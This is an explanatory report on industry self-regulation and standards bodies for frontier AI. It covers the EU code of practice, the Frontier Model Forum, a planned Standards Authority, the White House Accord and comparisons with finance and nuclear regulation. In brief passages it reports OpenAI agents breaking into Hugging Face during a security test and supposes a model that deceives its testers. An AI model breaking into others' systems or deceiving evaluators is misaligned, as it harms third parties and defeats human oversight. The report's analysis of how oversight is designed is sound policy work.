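Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, works more closely with industry. It convened MindForge, a consortium of banks, insurers and technology companies that has written a handbook on managing AI risk. In November 2025 the Authority proposed its own guidelines, which set out what it expects of firms. The handbook shows how firms can meet those expectations, with examples from consortium members. A bank that departs from such guidelines commits no offence, but the Authority can take this into account when it judges how risky the bank is.

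The arrangement lets smaller firms learn from larger ones, but practices that suit a large bank may be too expensive for a small insurer. The handbook's examples describe practices that some members had already adopted when they wrote it, so they are not evidence that the handbook changed any firm's practice.

China's AI Industry Alliance is one of the few industry channels that reach major developers directly. Several government ministries backed its creation in 2017, and a research institute under the industry ministry runs it day to day. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed its safety commitments. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour.

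The Alliance is close to the state, which changes the usual concern about a dual role. Chinese companies may sign a commitment because they don't want to offend the ministries, so a signature gives little evidence about a company's testing. Chinese developers also have binding duties, such as registering many public generative AI services with the authorities, so an improvement in safety could have come from the law rather than the Alliance.

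### A code that industry did not draft

The European Commission's AI Office instead appointed independent experts, including the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to chair the working groups and draft the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The code explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of such models to document them and respect copyright. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

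Close to 1,000 people and organisations took part, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. The companies commented on the drafts and had their own meetings with the chairs, but they did not control the text. The final version appeared in July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission and the member states then accepted it as an adequate way to comply. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse must find another way. The code is therefore similar to endorsed guidance, except that the industry didn't write it.

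Independent chairs reduce the bias that worried Crawford and Sobel, but they know less than the developers about how the newest models work. The chairs therefore had to ask the companies, which had reasons to exaggerate the difficulty of some measures. Campaign groups complained that the companies had privileged access to the chairs, and several companies complained that the drafts demanded too much. The final text leaves developers much discretion. Each developer writes its own safety framework and proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators for the most capable models, but there are exceptions, such as when it can't find qualified ones.

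Most of the large developers signed the code even though it was drafted independently, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta might have signed a code written by an industry association, but perhaps because its requirements were weaker.

The signatures are not evidence of safer conduct, because several signatories had published safety frameworks before the code existed. Better evidence would be a test that a company added because of the code, or a release it delayed after an outside evaluation. The Commission is best placed to find such cases because signatories send it their frameworks and model reports, which the public does not see in full. It could not fine model providers until August 2026, so companies made any earlier changes without the threat of a penalty. Comparing signatories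 with Meta would not show whether the code made companies safer either, because Meta is only one company and it chose not to sign.

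## Plans for an industry standards body for frontier AI

The EU had independent experts draft its code, but the largest American developers have been planning to write safety standards themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 they first sought a standards body backed by the government. When that plan stalled, they began designing one without government backing. They and three other companies also signed a one-page safety agreement with President Trump. The agreement's first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026.

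### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier developers already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. Its staff publish reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, and it helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million with money from members and philanthropists.

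In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. Suppose Anthropic's staff find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. They can warn Google and OpenAI, whose models may have the same weakness, without making the prompt public. The companies have good reason to share this information, because a disaster caused by one of them would damage them all. But each company decides what to report, and outsiders can't see the reports, so they can't tell how often members report their own problems.

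The Forum can translate safety practices and pass them on, but it does not inspect its members' models or fine a company that ignores its advice. It also reaches only its members, which in 2024 did not include xAI, Nvidia or any Chinese developer.

### Hassabis's proposal and the federal plan

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes it as a US-backed organisation that could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Companies would submit new models for review up to thirty days before release. The review would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

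In the second stage, review would become compulsory, so a company that waited a month for it would no longer lose sales to a rival that released its model immediately. One reason to begin with a voluntary stage is that tests of dangerous capabilities are new, and the body could find out which ones work before a failed test could keep a product off the market. The plan's weak point is the date when review becomes compulsory, because companies that benefit from a voluntary scheme will always be able to argue that the tests aren't ready.

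A review before release would also come too late to prevent some accidents, because AI agents can do harm before the public uses them. In July 2026, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. A reviewer who learned of such an attack could delay the model's release, but preventing the attack would also require rules for training and testing.

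An American review requirement would apply to a foreign company that wanted to sell its model in the United States. It would have much less effect on *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can run a copy. An American user could download one from abroad even if its developer had never applied for review.

Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but remained DeepMind's chair. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he has called for international standards, and in December he backed AI principles that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace. Companies helped write those principles too, but did not intend them to shape future regulation.

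Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a FINRA-like plan, and the White House drafted an executive order for a body that government and industry would run together. An order could have given the body official support and directed federal agencies to work with it. Requiring private companies to get a review before every release would probably have taken an act of Congress. FINRA's power over brokerages comes from statute, and a president can't normally create a licensing system without one.

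Accounts differ on why the plan stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both could be right, since the two executives' opposition may have swayed officials.

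The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model of self-regulatory organizations, an industry polices itself because it fears that the government will step in if it doesn't. These three companies had asked the government to step in, so the threat of federal oversight is unlikely to frighten them. The companies that oppose oversight had already seen the draft order stall, so they probably had less reason to fear it too.

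### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were talking privately before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

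On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The article's sources were unnamed people familiar with the plan, so the details may be incomplete or out of date.

The working group has discussed four main functions for the Authority. It would:

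- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

Among the plans for a standards body, a common testing standard could make the most difference to engineers. A company may, for example, have promised to test each model for dangerous hacking skills before release without specifying how many attempts the model gets, whether testers switch off its safeguards, or what result should stop the release. With a common standard, a regulator could compare one company's results with another's. But the standard could also leave dangers undetected if engineers train a model to pass the listed tests and nobody looks for dangers that the list leaves out.

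Incident rules also need to specify who can read the reports. If companies report only to the Authority, their competitors can learn from a mistake but the public may never hear of it. Auditors' qualifications need to be strict enough to stop a company from hiring a friendly consultant, but very strict requirements might leave only a few firms that already depend on the three founders for work.

According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Other reported candidates for senior posts include Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. 李 cautions that the companies had not formally approached every candidate and that some may no longer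 be under consideration.

The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, founder of the AI-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. He would therefore have ties to a company whose safety the Authority would judge and to a government centre whose work the Authority might duplicate. Few people know enough about this kind of testing to do the job, and most of them have worked with a developer or a government.

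The working group had not settled how the Authority would divide testing with CAISI. Some members doubted that the government centre had enough resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add tests to the ones it already runs. Additional tests would help if the two bodies worked separately, because a company would have to satisfy both. But if the Authority hired away CAISI's specialists, or officials cut the centre's budget because industry was doing the work, the government would know less about the models and so be less able to notice a lenient standard.

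Membership was also undecided. The Authority itself would write the criteria for which models count as "frontier" and need evaluation. The working group did not expect to cover Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, but their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

No one has set out the Authority's enforcement powers either, as Stan notes. FINRA can expel a brokerage from the business, but a company that left a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models. The Authority might gain some power if large customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on its approval. Even then, if the three founders supply most of the money, expelling one of them could leave the Authority badly short of funds.

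No established news organisation appears to have reported a launch by 4 December 2026. An automated website claimed that the Authority was operating by October, but nobody has confirmed this.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report about the Authority, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord is not limited to future machines that surpass people. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives who signed it: Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

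The companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and will make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent committee of the board will receive the findings and make sure managers fix the problems.

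The Accord covers training, which makes it broader in that respect than Hassabis's review before release. Its first layer would cover an agent that attacks another company during an internal test.

This structure closely resembles the way large American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires listed companies to have most of these, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards to apply. The Accord has no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

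Zuckerberg signed the Accord even though he had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should make its own products safe. The Accord's text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, begins from nearly the same position: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The promise to meet and agree on standards goes a little further than he had wanted, but he can sign it without accepting anyone's authority over Meta.

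The text is voluntary for now, though it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, but courts cannot enforce a moral obligation.

The government has other sources of information. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that in June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Its head, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, which supervises FINRA, so he knows how much public staff and legal authority that arrangement needs.

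### Deadlines agreed in December

Members of Trump's AI task force met the six signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement on X announcing the results. CNA lists xAI as SpaceX, which now owns it.

| Part of the Accord | Next step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
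| Internal oversight | Form a team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside assessment | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Standards for internal controls | Have minimum standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

For the first row, each company has to say by the end of December when it will introduce the technical controls, but it does not have to introduce them by then. This detail comes from *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, which quotes a longer passage of the statement than CNA does.

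The steps are also in an awkward order. Companies are to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will have to check. A company could deal with this by hiring the auditor to review its plans first and test its controls later. If the auditor instead helps design the controls, it will be judging its own work when it tests them.

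The signatories' commitment to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" is also ambiguous. It could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate one that each company writes for itself. A common minimum would let outsiders compare the companies, while separate ones could require very different things.

The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards on auditing their controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. The Forum may therefore take on some of the work that the three companies had planned for the Authority. That might suit Meta, which belonged to the Forum but opposed the federal version of a new body. It would also bring the Forum closer to monitoring its members, which it was not set up to do.

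### The case for going ahead without government

Supporters of the Authority can point out that the alternative, for now, is no common standard. The draft executive order stalled, and Congress moved slowly before the November elections. Meanwhile, developers kept releasing more capable models. Their engineers know how the models behave and can rewrite a test in weeks when a new danger appears. The delegation model supports this argument as long as the regulator knows very little and the companies' bias is modest.

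A common standard could also reduce the business that companies lose by being cautious. Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman have all supported slowing development or coordinating on safety. If OpenAI alone delays a model for an extra month of testing, Google and Anthropic may take its customers. If all three follow the same rule, each loses less business by waiting. Nuclear utilities similarly had a selfish reason to want strict inspections of one another.

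Critics doubt that companies will write strict rules for themselves. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. The working group's plans give critics a specific reason for concern, because the Authority would decide which models need testing and who may audit them, and no public agency could overrule it.

Supporters have a partial answer to this. The Authority would help outside testers and auditors, so companies would still face other checks if its board were lenient. State laws and the EU's AI Act also continue to apply, and a company that hid a serious danger could face lawsuits whatever the Authority had decided. None of this would make the Authority's own standards strict. Outside testing would be a stronger check if testers could publish their results without the Authority's permission.

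李 reports a more cynical objection from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which is that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating an organisation that may not solve the problem. The Forum was itself a response to worries about frontier AI in 2023. Supporters could reply that the Authority is meant to correct the Forum's main weakness, since the Authority might test models directly. To meet the objection, though, it would have to be able to act against a founder's wishes, for example by publishing the founder's failed test.

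### A narrow body under public law

Some people accept a self-regulatory organization (SRO) only if it has a narrow job and a public agency supervises it under a statute. Their strongest point is that Congress could supply what the Authority lacks by requiring every developer above a certain level of capability to join, giving companies a right of appeal, and letting an agency reject or replace the body's standards. Those powers would make the body more like FINRA, which has federal law behind it. The companies have borrowed FINRA's name, but no such law supports their plan.

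A statute would also reduce the legal risk of cooperation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an agreement on when a model is ready for sale could look like an agreement to restrict supply. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an industry standard against the harm to competition, so the Authority would not be automatically illegal. But its members would take a legal risk each time they agreed to hold back a product. Congress could specify which agreements are legal and have an agency approve them.

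On this view, the body should cover only a short list of severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because testing for them is largely technical. Elected officials should settle disputes over whether a chatbot is politically fair or how it should use copyrighted books. The short list would also give the largest companies fewer chances to write rules that hurt their rivals.

A narrow mandate can leave out the next danger. An AI body limited to biology and hacking might hesitate to act on a model that deceives its testers, as FINRA's predecessor hesitated over Allen Stanford's certificates. Defenders of a narrow mandate can answer that the supervising agency could add subjects through a public procedure. That would be slower than a decision by the companies' own board, but it would give people outside the industry a chance to object.

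Congress would also have to design the supervision carefully. In 2020 it let a private organisation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules for horse racing, subject to approval by the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court found this unconstitutional in 2022 because the commission couldn't change the rules itself. Congress gave the commission that power a few weeks later, but courts still disagreed about the organisation's power to enforce its rules. An AI statute would probably face similar legal challenges.

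Supporters of the industry's own plan can reply that an agency without the staff to test frontier models may also lack the staff to supervise a body that tests them. This objection is serious, but examining a standard and repeating a sample of the tests takes fewer people than doing everything from the beginning. Fees could pay for those people, much as nuclear companies' fees pay for the NRC's reviews. The remaining obstacle is that Congress would have to pass the law.

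### Whether standards would shut out competitors

Other critics fear that the Authority would be too hard on everyone except its founders. If testing, auditing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 percent. The large company might welcome an expensive standard even if it did nothing for safety, because it would keep the start-up out of the market.

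Companies have used standards in this way before. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, a 1988 US Supreme Court case, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a private safety code that many states and cities copied into law. They recruited 230 people to join the association behind the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. The court held that antitrust law could apply to the steel pipe makers' actions. The companies had used some real questions about plastic pipes and fire to make their case, which shows how hard it can be to separate a safety argument from a commercial one.

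The working group reportedly answers with a threshold based on what a model can do, so a start-up with a weak model would pay nothing. The critics can reasonably reply that the three founders would set the threshold and could lower it to cover a troublesome rival. An outside body could set the threshold instead, or the Authority could publish the evidence for each change and give other developers a vote.

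Open-weight developers also object that a standard might require a company to monitor how customers use a model, or to withdraw it after an accident. A developer that has published the model's files can do neither, even if the model is no more capable than a closed one. Supporters of strict rules would reply that this makes open models riskier, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies. Requiring withdrawal makes sense for a model that could help to start an epidemic, but applying that rule to every model above a general score would exclude many harmless ones.

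Closed models can also get in the way of safety. When Hugging Face tried to work out what the agents had done in the attack on it, safeguards made leading American models less useful, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 actions. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* reports that Nvidia cited this experience when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the founding members.

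Nvidia has its own interest in this argument, since people who run open models need chips. The incident is still good evidence that a standard written with only closed models in mind could hurt defenders. Supporters of such a standard could respond by giving verified security teams access to less restricted models. That would help an established company such as Hugging Face, but a small firm might not get approval in time to deal with an attack.

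Any membership rule the Authority chooses will probably disappoint someone. If the Authority leaves out Meta and open-source developers, as the working group expected to do at first, it avoids burdening them but cannot check their models. If it includes them, it covers more of the risk but gives three competitors more power over them. Giving those developers seats and votes would reduce that imbalance, but it would also give a say to companies that may want weaker rules.

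### The case for voluntary commitments

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours voluntary commitments. The best argument for them is that nobody knows much about how to test frontier models. Six companies trying six methods may discover which one finds the most problems, whereas a single standard that misses a problem would miss it in every company's models. Voluntary practices are also easier to abandon than regulations. Regulators found it very hard to remove credit ratings from the law after writing them into it.

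Companies have reasons to keep a promise even when no regulator can punish them for breaking it. A bank may refuse to buy a model from a supplier that lost its auditor, and an insurer may charge that supplier more. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, so a false public claim about safety carries some legal risk. The Accord could strengthen these pressures, because a board committee that receives a written warning cannot easily claim later that it didn't know.

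Responsible Care is a counterexample, since King and Lenox found that its members improved more slowly than other firms. Unlike Responsible Care, the Accord includes outside auditors from the start, but each company will hire its own, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there.

Companies would also learn more from competition between audit methods if they could see one another's results. Accounts of the Accord mention no duty to publish the auditors' findings, which go to the company's board. If one auditor's method catches a dangerous flaw that five others would have missed, other companies won't learn from it unless someone shares the finding. Customers and insurers can't reward a company for a good audit if they aren't allowed to read it.

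## Which lessons carry over from other industries to frontier AI

Hassabis based his model for a standards body on finance, but nuclear power's peer inspections are another possible model. Frontier AI resembles each industry in some ways, and a study of nine auditing regimes gives a method for deciding which similarities matter.

### Who inspects dangerous industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares eight American regimes with the EU's regime for large online platforms. The American regimes include those for aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each regime, the paper examines who develops the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

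They then rated each industry low, medium or high on several factors. Four of these make up what they call *criticality*: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Government bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, government bodies take part in all three jobs. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision, because there are too many devices for officials to test and a faulty one does little harm.

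Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps. A government first asks whether an audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor that it appoints should do it. If not, the government asks who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most cheaply. It then picks the type of auditor that fits. For AI, they conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests for severe dangers, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance, most of its security, and its scores on standard benchmarks.

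They estimate that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff, based on scaling other agencies' staff to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Scaling aviation's 1,800 auditing staff gave an estimate of 600 to 900, while scaling the 40 in nuclear cybersecurity gave 1,250 to 2,000. The researchers acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to workload, which is partly why the results vary so much. If six developers each release three major models a year, there are 18 models to test, regardless of the industry's revenue.

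The study describes who does the auditing, but not whether the auditing works. In aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. The ratings are also rough. On a scale from 1 to 3, AI's average could be anywhere from 1.7, slightly above finance, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. The method therefore supports a large public role only if one already believes that AI's risks are high.

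One historical pattern in the study is harder to dismiss. In aviation, health care and parts of cybersecurity, public bodies first learned the subject through their own access to companies, then wrote standard guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. The American plans of 2026 mostly reverse this order, with the industry writing standards first and the government perhaps supervising later. By then the government may know too little about the subject to judge what it is supervising.

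### Comparing frontier AI with finance and nuclear power

| | American brokerage | American nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | More than 3,000 | A few dozen at most | About six leading American developers, plus foreign rivals |
| Agreed measurements | Accounts, prices and records of orders | Radiation, shutdowns and equipment tests | Few, and they date quickly |
| Effect of one firm's accident on the others | Usually small | Could turn the public against every plant | Could bring strict laws for all, or customers for rivals |
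| Secrecy | Many prices are public | Peer reviews are confidential, but the NRC can read them | Trade secrets, and findings that could help an attacker |
| Pace of change | New products within months | Plants run for decades | Models change within weeks |
| Government backstop | The SEC can overrule FINRA | The NRC licenses plants and keeps inspectors there | Voluntary federal testing and some state laws |

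Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power than to securities dealing in its number of firms. Stein and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. They assume that two AI developers have 25 percent each and four have 12.5 percent each, which gives 1,875. The index is 1,500 for nuclear generation and 615 for securities dealing. A small group can watch its members closely, but it can't easily expel one.

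AI developers compete for the same customers, unlike most nuclear utilities, which makes their industry look more like finance. After a serious accident, the public might turn against AI in general, which would give every developer a reason to police the others. Or customers might just switch suppliers, and the other developers would gain. Nobody knows which reaction to expect, so relying on peer pressure alone would be unwise.

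Measurement is harder in AI than in either industry. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models almost weekly. A certificate for one version may be poor evidence about the next, and a thirty-day review before release has the same problem. Ball would therefore regulate the company and its practices rather than each model. This avoids repeated approvals but shifts the audit towards management systems, and outside certification of those systems had no clear effect on pollution in the chemical industry.

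The weakness of government enforcement in AI matters most, because both older arrangements depend on a strong regulator. The managers of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored their peers' criticism for years, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant. An AI standards body founded today could copy the nuclear operators' confidential reviews, but no federal agency has comparable power over AI developers.

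### A few developers and thousands of deployers

Regulators often work through an industry association because it can reach firms that regulators can't. That reason hardly applies to frontier developers, since there are few enough for an official to contact each one directly. An association could give officials the knowledge of the models that they lack, but they could also get it by hiring specialists and securing a legal right of access.

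The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would regulate AI developers directly. It covers any company that has trained or started training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its duties grow with the company's size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. One of the bill's sponsors says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies".

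The case for using industry associations is stronger for companies that deploy AI than for those that develop frontier models. A regulator can't contact every bank, clinic and shop that uses AI, and about half of British firms already turn to business organisations for help with rules. A mistake in one association's guidance for dentists would also usually do less damage than a mistake in the safety standard for a model that millions of people use. The three-step method supports the same conclusion, since private auditors are suited to large numbers of less critical audits. A company that uses AI to run an electricity grid would be an exception.

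Small companies that adapt open-weight models fit neither description. There may be too many for a regulator to contact, and some would never join an association. If one of them strips the safeguards from a capable model, the result may be unsafe even though the company is small. App stores and hosting companies may be better placed than any industry body to reach these firms, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner suggested for chatbots.

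### Five questions about an AI standards body

Nine days after Hassabis published his proposal, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set out five unresolved questions in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI. They think a FINRA-like body is a reasonable idea, but that its success will depend on its design.

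The three experts' first concern about independence is funding. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators with borrowers that paid the credit rating agencies before 2008. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors, but the experts warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests change and the board gradually neglects the public's interests. Checking governors for conflicts only when they are appointed would miss this.

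National security is harder because finance offers no precedent. A body that tests every leading model before release would learn things hostile governments want to know, which would make it a target for spies. If it responds by working closely with intelligence agencies, it could become an extension of them without their legal controls. If it avoids sensitive subjects, it could miss the most dangerous capabilities. Stein and colleagues would require security clearances for testers with access to the internals of highly capable models, which would protect the findings but shrink the pool of testers.

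Their third question concerns legitimacy. Allied governments may not accept a body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards. Americans may distrust a body that studies only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. This is a problem for anyone who wants a narrow mandate, because it would leave out much of what the public worries about. A narrow body could at least avoid describing its approval as proof that a model is safe in general.

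Developers currently decide which outsiders may test each model release, and they require a confidentiality agreement. A tester who reports something embarrassing may not be invited back. Congress could fix this with a right of access, but a law can't supply the skilled testers needed to use that right, and most of them work for private companies.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of testing frontier models. The best models soon get nearly full marks on a benchmark, and published results often leave out how uncertain they are. Even a sound result may have no effect, because there are no established standards for using test scores to decide whether to release a model.

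### Separate money for separate jobs

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose dividing the work into three functions that are separate in structure and funding. *Specifications* define what counts as "safe" or "tested". *Infrastructure* is the shared equipment and software for running tests. *Evaluation* means testing a particular model and judging the result.

The three experts would bar AI companies from funding the writing of specifications and would spend the companies' money on infrastructure instead, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that develops AI benchmarks. For example, a specification might say that a model must not help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and set how many times testers must try to get that help. The infrastructure would be the secure computers they use for those tests. A company that could weaken the specification would help itself and every other developer,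 but if it pays for the computers, all evaluators can use them.

The division is sensible but incomplete. People who write standards tend to require what the available tools can measure. If the companies build good tools for multiple-choice tests and poor ones for watching agents over several days, the standard may rely on multiple-choice tests. Someone without industry funding should decide which tools to build, even if companies pay for them.

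The complete ban on industry money may also be too strict. If a body depends on gifts from companies, they can influence it by threatening to stop giving, but they can't withhold a fee that the law requires. Reactor owners pay for much of the NRC's work through such fees, and Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of industry fees and public money for AI auditing. A compulsory fee would probably be steadier than philanthropy, although companies could still lobby Congress to cut it.

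### What competitors may agree on

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. For most others, including agreements on technical standards, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The table gives a rough guide to how courts might treat agreements between AI developers.

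| Agreement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Use one method to test models' hacking skills | Usually lawful, especially if companies may add tests of their own |
| Warn one another about a way around safeguards | Usually lawful if the warning leaves out prices and product plans |
| Hold back any model that fails a common test | Uncertain, because it keeps a product off the market |
| Stop training new models for six months | Very risky, because it directly limits what companies produce |
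| Refuse to deal with developers that lack the body's approval | Risky if the approved companies dominate the market |
| Ask Congress together for stricter rules | Generally protected as political activity |

The agreements that would do most to relieve competitive pressure are therefore among the riskiest under antitrust law, and a good motive might not make them legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, and left that judgement to Congress. Courts might reject the same defence from AI developers that agreed to slow down together.

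A standards body can also be liable for what its members do in its name. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people connected with a maker of boiler safety devices used their positions in the society to issue a letter that cast doubt on a competitor's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI standards body would need strict rules on who may interpret its standards, particularly for models that belong to its founders' competitors.

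Ball argues that developers need a third party to pass safety information between them, because sharing it directly could break antitrust law. The third party can remove commercial details from a warning before sending it on. But using a third party does not make an illegal agreement legal, because courts look at what the competitors agreed to as well as who carried the messages.

The companies have some safer options. Each can decide by itself to delay a model. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards body may have to pay if it registers and follows open, balanced procedures, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

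### Verifiers licensed by government

An *independent verifier* is an outside organisation, not run by the industry, that checks a developer's safety practices. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the best-developed case for using such verifiers. Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical ability to write detailed AI rules, and industry lacks the democratic authority to make choices about values. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy the service they propose.

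In one proposed scheme, the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and can switch. The regulators compete on price and convenience. The government checks their results and can take away their licences, which is meant to stop them from competing on leniency.

One example is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license companies whose methods give high confidence that attackers can't get such help from the model. As the science improved, the panel could replace this general standard with numerical ones.

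The scheme works best where results are easy to count. A government can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different private regulators. But biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that a regulator is effective. The expert panel would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, so the government would still need the expertise it was trying to get from them.

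Numerical targets also don't guarantee a useful test. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Developers know exactly what to achieve, but the standard's effect on the quality and cost of AI services remains unknown.

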